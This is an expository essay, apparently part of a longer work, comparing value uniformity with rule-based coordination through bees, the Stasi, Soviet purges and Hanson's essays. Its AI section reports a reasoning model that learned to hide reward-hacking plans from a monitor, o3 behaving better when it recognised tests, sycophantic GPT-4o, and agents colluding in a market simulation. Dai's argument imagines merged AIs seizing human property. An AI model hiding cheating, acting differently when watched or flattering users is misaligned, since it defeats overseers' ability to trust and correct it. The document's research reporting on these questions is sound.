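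In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested whether honeybee workers remove each other's eggs by placing male eggs in hives and tracking which survived. Within a day, workers had removed about 98 per cent of the eggs laid by other workers, while roughly half of the queens' eggs remained. Workers seem to remove many queens' eggs by mistake, though moving the eggs may have caused some of the losses. In undisturbed hives, workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

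Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species that removed workers' eggs more effectively. This makes sense if laying takes time and energy away from other work. A worker has to lay 50 eggs to expect one survivor when 98 per cent of them will die. Effective policing can therefore take little effort, because it leaves few eggs to find and destroy.

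The comparison also shows that good behaviour is not reliable evidence of matching interests. In species where workers were less closely related, their interests matched less closely, but they laid fewer eggs in colonies with a queen because policing was stricter. When colonies lost their queen and policing broke down, the pattern reversed, and workers showed more restraint in species where they were more closely related.

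Efficiency, as well as relatedness, can favor policing in insect colonies. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers have neglected the harm that egg-laying workers do to the colony. If workers who lay eggs do less other work, stopping them can benefit the colony even when the police are no more closely related to the queen's sons than to the workers' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) also presents efficiency as a main reason for policing.

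Policing also depends on workers reliably telling the queen's eggs from those of other workers. Common wasp queens mark their eggs with chemicals that also signal the queen's fertility. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains that one hormone is linked to both fertility and these chemicals, which may make the signal hard to fake.

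Some bees evade policing. Since about 1990, a line of nearly identical Cape honeybee workers has been invading the hives of another South African subspecies. The residents fail to remove many of the invaders' eggs, which develop into more female invaders that do little work, and the hive eventually collapses.

### Informers in East Germany

Unlike cells and bees, people may treat everyone around them differently when they know someone could be watching. In the 1980s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one for every 75 people in the country. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

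*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different. Central government set nearly all other policy, but each district's Stasi office chose how to watch its territory. The study also uses the density of informers in the rest of each district to predict the density in the border county, which isolates the differences that came from district strategy rather than from the county itself.

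They then used surveys up to 2010 to follow people who had lived in these counties in 1989. On average, 0.38 per cent of a county's population were informers who spied directly on others. The table gives the estimated effect of raising that share by one standard deviation, or about 0.14 percentage points.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
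| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of those in work | 84 euros lower |

Political interest and engagement were already lower just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment emerged by the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues think lost trust led to the economic damage, partly by reducing how much education people got.

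Surveillance may have reduced earnings by far more than it cost to run. An increase of 0.14 percentage points means one more informer for about every 700 people. If half of those people worked and each earned 84 euros less a month, they would together lose about 30,000 euros a month for each extra informer. This is only a rough illustration, because the number of informers also reflects whatever else the Stasi did in a county.

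Several checks support the study's findings. Across the chosen borders, the density of informers was unrelated to voter turnout, unemployment and other conditions in the 1920s and 1930s. Adjusting for the number of political arrests hardly changed the results. But the results depend heavily on the method. In a simple comparison of all counties, people in the more heavily watched ones were slightly more trusting. The negative effect on trust became significant only after the researchers compared neighbouring counties and adjusted for other differences. The effect on self-employment was not significant at the 10 per cent level under two stricter tests.

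Lost trust can undo some of what shared values achieve. Citizens who suspect that any colleague may be an informer resemble the two AIs that had identical values but were too unsure of each other to share resources.

The Stasi looked for opponents of the ruling party, not for people whose values differed from those of other East Germans. About 2.7 million people left the country between 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, so dissatisfaction was widespread. If most citizens want their rulers gone, a secret police force that protects the rulers suppresses a value the citizens share. The East German figures therefore measure what people lose when a state suppresses dissent, which may differ from what it takes to keep a willing group's values matched.

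### Purges and the choice between loyalty and competence

Stalin's purge of the Red Army shows what can happen when a ruler removes suspects on very weak evidence. According to the historian Roger Reese, the army discharged about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and had reinstated about 11,600 of them by May 1940. The state thus later judged at least a third of them fit to serve. Some of the others, including three of the army's five marshals, were dead.

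It's hard to say how much the purge contributed to the army's defeats in 1941. The army was growing very quickly at the same time, and Reese considers that growth a more important cause of its shortage of trained officers. Comparing the army before and after the purge would mix the two effects.

*Fighting for Tyranny*, by Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov, avoids this problem by comparing soldiers from different places, using more than 100 million Soviet personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from areas with more repression before the war were less likely to desert or surrender and more likely to fight to the death, but they won fewer medals for bravery. The researchers conclude that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative. They studied Stalin's repression of the whole population, so their results do not measure the effect of removing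 officers.

The secret police were not safe either. Nikolai Yezhov directed them during the worst of the terror, and Stalin's government had him shot in 1940.

A ruler can try to avoid purges by appointing people who are unlikely to rebel. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why this may mean choosing less able people. In their model, a competent minister is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed.

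For example, suppose plotters approach a minister, and half of all such plots would succeed. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to him and joining a failed one is worth −3. A mediocre minister who cannot tell them apart expects

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

so he stays loyal. An able minister judges correctly nine times out of ten. When he thinks a plot will succeed, he expects

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

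so he joins it. The two men have exactly the same values and differ only in ability. A secure ruler who faces few plots can afford the able minister, but a weak ruler may prefer the mediocre one and accept worse government.

This trade-off exists because the minister and the ruler want different things. If they shared values, the minister's judgement would help the ruler defeat plots. Matching values can therefore let a system stay safe without giving up ability, but only if the match can be verified, because a ruler who cannot tell a loyal minister from a patient traitor has the same reason to fear competence in both.

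### Correcting an AI model

An AI developer can retrain a model instead of removing it, and sometimes this takes very little computing. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model, and that is often harder to find out than to fix.

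Correction can also reduce a model's ability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and co-authors trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, direct refusals improved safety the most but also reduced reasoning ability the most, while training on refusals that included some reasoning had a smaller effect on both.

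Anthropic has measured the extra computing and false positives that monitoring causes in a related task, using classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's conversations for help with making dangerous weapons. In early 2025 it reported that the classifiers increased computing by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 increased computing by only about 1 per cent and refused 0.05 per cent of requests. The classifiers guard mainly against misuse by people and do not look for divergent values in the model, but they show that better design can quickly reduce both the extra computing and the false positives.

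Punishing a model for signs of bad intentions can remove the evidence a developer needs to detect them. Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes wrote down plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it cheated less at first. With enough of this training, it learned to cheat without writing down the plan, so a monitor that read its reasoning caught it less often.

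A more successful correction raises a similar doubt. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and co-authors at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or hiding information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also identified tests as tests more often, and models tend to behave better when they do this, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

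Suppressing divergence can also delay improvements. In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model three days after completing its release, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company could restore the previous version quickly, but it lost the update's improvements until it could separate them from the flattery.

### Does policing take more per member as a system grows?

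The answer depends partly on how much harm one divergent member can do. Suppose each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging, as before, and each round of inspection independently catches 90 per cent of the divergent members who remain. After k rounds, a system of n members can expect to have missed

n × (1/10,000) × (1/10)^k

If a single missed member could destroy the whole system, it might want this number to be no more than 0.01. The system must then remove anyone who fails even one inspection. If each round also wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound members, the totals are:

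| Members | Rounds for each member | Total inspections | Sound members wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 4 | 4 million | 3.9% |
| 100 million | 6 | 600 million | 5.9% |

Each hundredfold increase in size adds two rounds per member, so the burden on each member grows much more slowly than the system. If divergent members can harm only their immediate neighbours, the system can accept the same small share of them at any size, so two rounds are enough for 100 million members as well as for 10,000.

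Inspecting the inspectors requires few extra inspectors. If one inspector can handle 75 members, and every inspector also needs inspecting, the total number of inspectors approaches 1/74 of the membership instead of 1/75. The greater difficulty is that the inspectors' own instructions have to pass through more layers, so the inspection system has the same control loss as any other large hierarchy.

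Few measurements compare systems of different sizes. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers of one ant species left each other's eggs alone in small, new colonies and began to destroy them only once the colony was large, although their relatedness had not changed. Policing looks like a burden that comes with size, but workers in new colonies do not seem to reproduce, so there may be nothing for them to police.

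A state's population alone clearly does not determine how much effort it puts into suppressing divergence. The Stasi had a notably large regular staff compared with other Eastern Bloc secret services, although the Soviet Union had about 17 times as many people as East Germany. What rulers fear and how they choose to respond probably matter more.

Correcting identical copies of an AI model can take less work per copy as their number grows, because a developer can correct one set of weights and then copy the result. A correction that takes 1,000 hours of work comes to one hour per copy for 1,000 copies and less than four seconds per copy for a million. Side effects are copied too, so a correction that makes the model worse at reasoning affects every copy.

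## When is it cheaper to coordinate by rules than by making values uniform?

A developer can retrain its own copies of a model, but most systems include members it can't retrain, such as rival firms, foreign states and AIs with other owners. They can still live and work together if they follow common rules. Hanson has argued that following common rules usually matters more than sharing values.

### Law in place of shared values

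Hanson argued for relying on law over shared values in his essay *Prefer Law To Values*, which Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. He expected them to look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they wanted and be safe from theft and violence, and doubted that they would compare countries by how people there answered a survey about values.

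He thought people should judge future robots in the same way. As long as robots are about as capable as humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, humans would resemble retired immigrants living on their savings, and would mainly need the robots to respect their property.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would lead to disaster by human standards. Hanson replied that people have learned to live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The parties need to know how the other will behave and have a way to translate each other's languages, but they don't need to share values. In his view, large-scale peace depends mostly on making commitments and monitoring important acts.

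He added that similar tastes can make competition worse. Suppose two families are choosing between a house with a sea view and one with a mountain view, and each values its favourite at 10 and the other house at 4. If their favourites differ, both get what they want, for a total of 20. If both prefer the sea, one has to take the mountain view, the total falls to 14, and they bid up the price of the sea view. But these families have symmetric preferences, since each wants the view for itself, so the example doesn't count against shared values in the strict sense.

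After readers objected, Hanson explained that he thought worrying about how much robots' values differ overall from human values distracts people from better precautions. He did not think robots were harmless or that their values made no difference. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. He also wanted robots to settle disputes among themselves through the same institutions they use with humans, and he wanted those institutions to make as few formal distinctions between humans and robots as possible.

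### Replies to Hanson

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, agreed with Hanson that sharing values does little for you if each party holds them on its own behalf, as when you and an AI both enjoy croquet. But people who hope to give AI human values want it to care whether they themselves get what they enjoy. Grace thought this would in principle be far better than trade. She compared what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if everyone in it wanted above all to please them.

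Grace still expected law to matter more in practice, because outsiders can check it more easily. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its employees the toilet breaks that the law requires, but would find it almost impossible to work out whether the company's decisions about breaks were the best ones under an agreed set of values. An AI's developer might have good reason to trust its values, but everyone else would have to trust the developer. She made an exception for a single AI that quickly came to control everything, which she thought unlikely. Nobody could enforce a rule against such an AI, so its values would matter most.

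Dai objected that Hanson's retired humans are safe only while the AIs need the law to deal with each other. Suppose the AIs could increase their wealth by 1 per cent by seizing everything humans own, but breaking property law would make them distrust each other and cost them 5 per cent. They would leave human property alone. If they can merge, they no longer need property law among themselves, so the 5 per cent loss disappears and the 1 per cent gain is enough reason to seize human property. Dai concluded that working to preserve human law into an age of AI would probably be futile. He added that even if many humans survived in retirement, most of what the future could have contained might still be lost.

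The protection could also fail without any merging, if AIs found a way to rob humans without weakening the law among themselves. Human societies have often done this. European settlers, for example, enforced property law among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples. Hanson's advice to avoid formal distinctions addresses this danger, but it would work only if the AIs kept following it after they no longer needed human goodwill.

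Dai's argument works only if nearly all the powerful AIs merge. If two large groups remained and could not verify each other's values, they would still need treaties, though those treaties might not protect humans.

### How societies live with disagreement

Human societies provide the main evidence that rules can work without shared values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together while people go on disagreeing about values. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road. Legislators who oppose each other on most issues can still pass laws as long as they follow the legislature's procedures.

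The essay treats disagreement about values as permanent and discusses how people can live together anyway. It rejects the assumption, which it attributes to much writing on AI alignment, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of values.

Leibo and colleagues give several reasons why people obey rules they dislike. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the process seemed legitimate. A state may use force, as the American government did to desegregate schools. Powerful groups may uphold a system because they benefit from it, and others may comply out of habit. A society can therefore function even when many of its members only act as if they agree with its rules.

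The essay offers no new measurements, and its examples don't show how much disagreement a society can survive. It also accepts that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held norms about procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. So a society's members may need some agreement, but much less than a shared ranking of every outcome.

In the LessWrong discussion *Societal and technological progress*, a commenter objected that few people want to impose agreement on values, since different people can want different things. A reply defending the essay argued that values are not fixed, because conventions, norms and institutions shape what people want. If so, a rule can gradually change its followers' values as well as their behaviour, which makes rules and shared values less distinct alternatives than Hanson's titles suggest.

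Leibo and colleagues also describe a drawback of giving every AI system the same standards. An AI that can't tell whether its user is in a quiet library or a busy casino has to behave in a way acceptable in the library. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. They would prefer many specialised systems, with users, developers, platforms and regulators each setting some of the rules. They worry most that one entity or close alliance might gain overwhelming power, the case in which Grace also thought rules would fail.

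### What uniformity costs

People who agree with each other find it easier to work together, but they may learn less. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents an economic theory of this trade-off in firms. In the theory, shared beliefs lead managers to delegate more and monitor less. Employees are more satisfied, put more effort into carrying out decisions, communicate more and waste less time trying to influence their bosses. The firm also coordinates faster, but its members experiment less and collect less information.

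Agreement can discourage learning, as a simple example (not Van den Steen's) shows. Two managers must choose one of two products to launch. The wrong choice loses 100, and a test that reveals the right one costs 10. If both are 95 per cent sure of the first product, they expect to lose only 5 by launching it untested, so they skip the test. If each is 95 per cent sure of a different product and they would otherwise toss a coin, each expects to lose 50 without the test, so both want it.

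Whether agreement helps the firm depends on how good the managers' judgement is. If people who feel 95 per cent sure are right 95 per cent of the time, the managers who agree lose 5 on average, while those who disagree spend 10 on the test. But if people who feel that sure are right only 70 per cent of the time, the managers who agree lose 30 on average, while those who disagree still spend 10.

The managers in this example have different beliefs, but both may want the firm to succeed. In principle, a system could give its members the same values and keep their beliefs varied, though this may be hard in practice. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) shows how firms acquire shared beliefs and values, often unintentionally, as they screen recruits, attract like-minded people and learn together under a manager. It also suggests that success may strengthen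 a firm's culture, so a link between strong cultures and good performance doesn't prove that the culture caused the success.

Pressure to agree can also hide disagreement. People can't see each other's beliefs and preferences, so they infer them from behaviour. Li and Van den Steen (2020) argue in *Birds of a Feather* that this can lead people to enforce norms they privately reject. An employee who thinks long hours are pointless might criticise a colleague for leaving early, to avoid looking uncommitted. If everyone does this, the firm loses the information open dissent would have provided, and its members' values still don't match.

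Uniformity also makes members more likely to fail together. Suppose each of a bank's 100 branch managers has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a lending policy that ruins the branch. On average ten branches fail, whether the managers decide separately or all follow the same reasoning. But if their errors are independent, there is practically no chance that even half the branches fail, whereas if they all reason alike, there is a 10 per cent chance that every branch fails at once. A bank that could survive losing ten branches might prefer some disagreement among its managers.

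A uniform group may also be slow to notice that conditions have changed. Suppose a new method has become better than the usual one, and a group of 1,000 will adopt it as soon as one member tries it. If each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying it in a given year, the group waits 1.6 years on average. If stronger agreement reduces that chance to 1 in 10,000, the average wait rises to 10.5 years. This may partly explain why firms with strong cultures lost much of their advantage in the volatile industries Sørensen studied.

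Differences between members do not produce these benefits automatically, since a dissenting member adds little if everyone ignores them. *Synergy from diversity* (van Knippenberg, Nishii and Dwertmann, 2020) reviews research on diverse teams and concludes that organisations need practices designed to make teams combine their different information and perspectives.

### How much divergence is worth removing?

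A system that wants less divergence has to compare the harm that divergent members do with the cost of having fewer of them. Suppose a share d of members are divergent and each does harm worth 100, so the harm is 100d when spread over all members. Suppose also that reducing the share to d costs c × ln(1/d) per member, where ln is the natural logarithm. This means that every halving of the share costs the same amount, about 0.69c. The total per member is

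100d + c × ln(1/d)

Its slope is 100 − c/d, which is zero when

d = c/100

The best share is therefore 2 per cent when c is 2 and 6 per cent when c is 6.

| Divergent share | Harm per member | Total when c = 2 | Total when c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14.6 | 23.8 |
| 6% | 6 | 11.6 | 22.9 |
| 2% | 2 | 9.8 | 25.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.2 | 28.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 13.9 | 41.5 |

When c is 2, each halving costs about 1.4. Going from 4 to 2 per cent is worthwhile because it prevents harm worth 2, but halving again to 1 per cent is not, because it prevents harm worth only 1.

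The best share is never zero, because ln(1/d) grows without limit as d approaches zero. This result assumes that each halving of d takes the same effort. The assumption fails for changes to an AI model's weights, since an operator can compare copies and easily find every altered one. It is more plausible for values that a system can only infer from behaviour, because the last few divergent members are likely to be the best at hiding.

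The calculation can also show when rules are worth having. A rule may not change anyone's values, but it can limit the harm that a divergent member does. For example, a firm that requires a second signature on large payments makes each dishonest employee less dangerous. If a rule cuts the harm from 100 to 25, the best share becomes c/25, or 8 per cent when c is 2. The system then needs to spend less on matching values, and its lowest possible total falls by

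c × ln(100/25) = 1.39c

The rule is therefore worth adopting if it costs less than 2.8 per member when c is 2, or less than 8.3 when c is 6. A more costly rule can be worth adopting when values are harder to match.

### When one member can destroy the system

Tolerating 2 per cent makes sense only if harm grows in proportion to the number of divergent members. Suppose instead that a single divergent member will destroy a system that is worth 100 to each of its n members. The expected loss per member is then

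100 × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ]

When divergence is very rare, this is about 100nd, so the best share is about c/(100n). In a system of 1,000 members with c equal to 2, the best share falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, and the total per member rises from 9.8 to about 24. Even at that lower share, there is about a 2 per cent chance that someone diverges and destroys the system.

If c is 6, the same system spends and loses about 64 per member in total. The total rises as the system grows and passes 100 at about 380,000 members. Beyond that size, matching values well enough to keep the system safe costs more than the system is worth.

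A rule that stops anyone from causing catastrophic harm alone can be much cheaper than making values uniform. The American military, for instance, requires two people to act together to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of a system is divergent, and only divergent members would destroy it or help someone else to. If each member of a 1,000-member system has one chance to destroy it alone, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent. If each also needs the help of a randomly chosen partner, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

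That figure assumes that members diverge independently and can't choose their partners. If copies of an AI model diverge for the same reason, a divergent copy will probably have a divergent partner, and the rule will give little protection. A partner with different training would be safer, even if its values matched the system's slightly less well.

### What rules need in order to work

Members who share values may do the right thing without supervision, but a rule often has to be enforced. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that ran two competing firms in a simulated market. Each firm made two products and tried to maximise its own profit. The firms could earn more by colluding to divide the market, with each making mainly one product.

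The experimenters used six pairings of models and ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first condition, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program searched the public sales data for signs of collusion and could warn, fine or suspend a firm, which could later regain good standing.

The written ban produced no reliable improvement. Enforcement reduced severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, and the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The enforcement program did not change the agents' aim or rewrite their decisions, so rules can work even when members' interests remain opposed. But the program had access to every firm's output, which makes violations much easier to detect than usual.

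Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which enforcement deters an agent that cares only about profit:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is the penalty's size. If collusion earns an extra 20 and p is 0.25, the penalty must be at least 80. If better concealment halves p, the minimum doubles to 160. Harsher penalties do more harm when they fall on innocent members, so enforcement shares some of the drawbacks of policing values. The experimenters kept their system small because every added rule takes work to run and creates new opportunities for exploitation.

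Rules can also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a delivery robot's rules forbid it to enter private gardens, and it sees a child drowning in a pond in one. A robot that shared its owner's values would go in, while one that followed the rule literally would stay on the pavement. Legal systems deal with many such cases through exceptions and interpretation, and in many countries a rescuer would have a defence to trespass.

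Researchers hope to give AI systems similar methods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours general principles whose meaning comes partly from particular cases, much as judges apply earlier decisions to new disputes. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose using legal rules and reasoning to guide AI systems, but they call this a lower bound on good behaviour and expect it to work alongside other methods. The more judgement a rule requires, the more its results depend on the values of whoever interprets it, and the harder it is for an outsider to check whether a member has followed it. This weakens the advantage Grace saw in law.

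Even a good rule helps only if everyone understands it the same way. In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 crashed near New York, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The Colombian crew and the air traffic controllers all wanted the aircraft to land safely. The crew had told the controllers that they were running out of fuel but had not declared an emergency, which would have required the controllers to act at once.

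Members with different values also have to agree on which rules to follow. Kolt and colleagues point out that courts can often settle whether an act is lawful when people can't agree on whether it is moral. But someone must first decide whose law applies. An AI system's developer, servers and user might be in three different countries whose laws conflict.

Each party will prefer the rules that suit it best. Suppose two firms must adopt a common technical standard. Each would earn 2 under its own standard and 1 under its rival's, and both would earn nothing if they failed to agree. Each has a reason to hold out for its own standard, although either would be better than none. Leibo and colleagues describe similar obstacles to global rules on AI safety. Countries may hesitate to start because they disagree about how to share the costs or doubt that others will join, and once the rules exist,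 each may be tempted to enjoy the added safety without contributing. Firms that cared only about their combined profit would have no reason to hold out for either standard, but like the two drivers, they would still have to settle on the same one.
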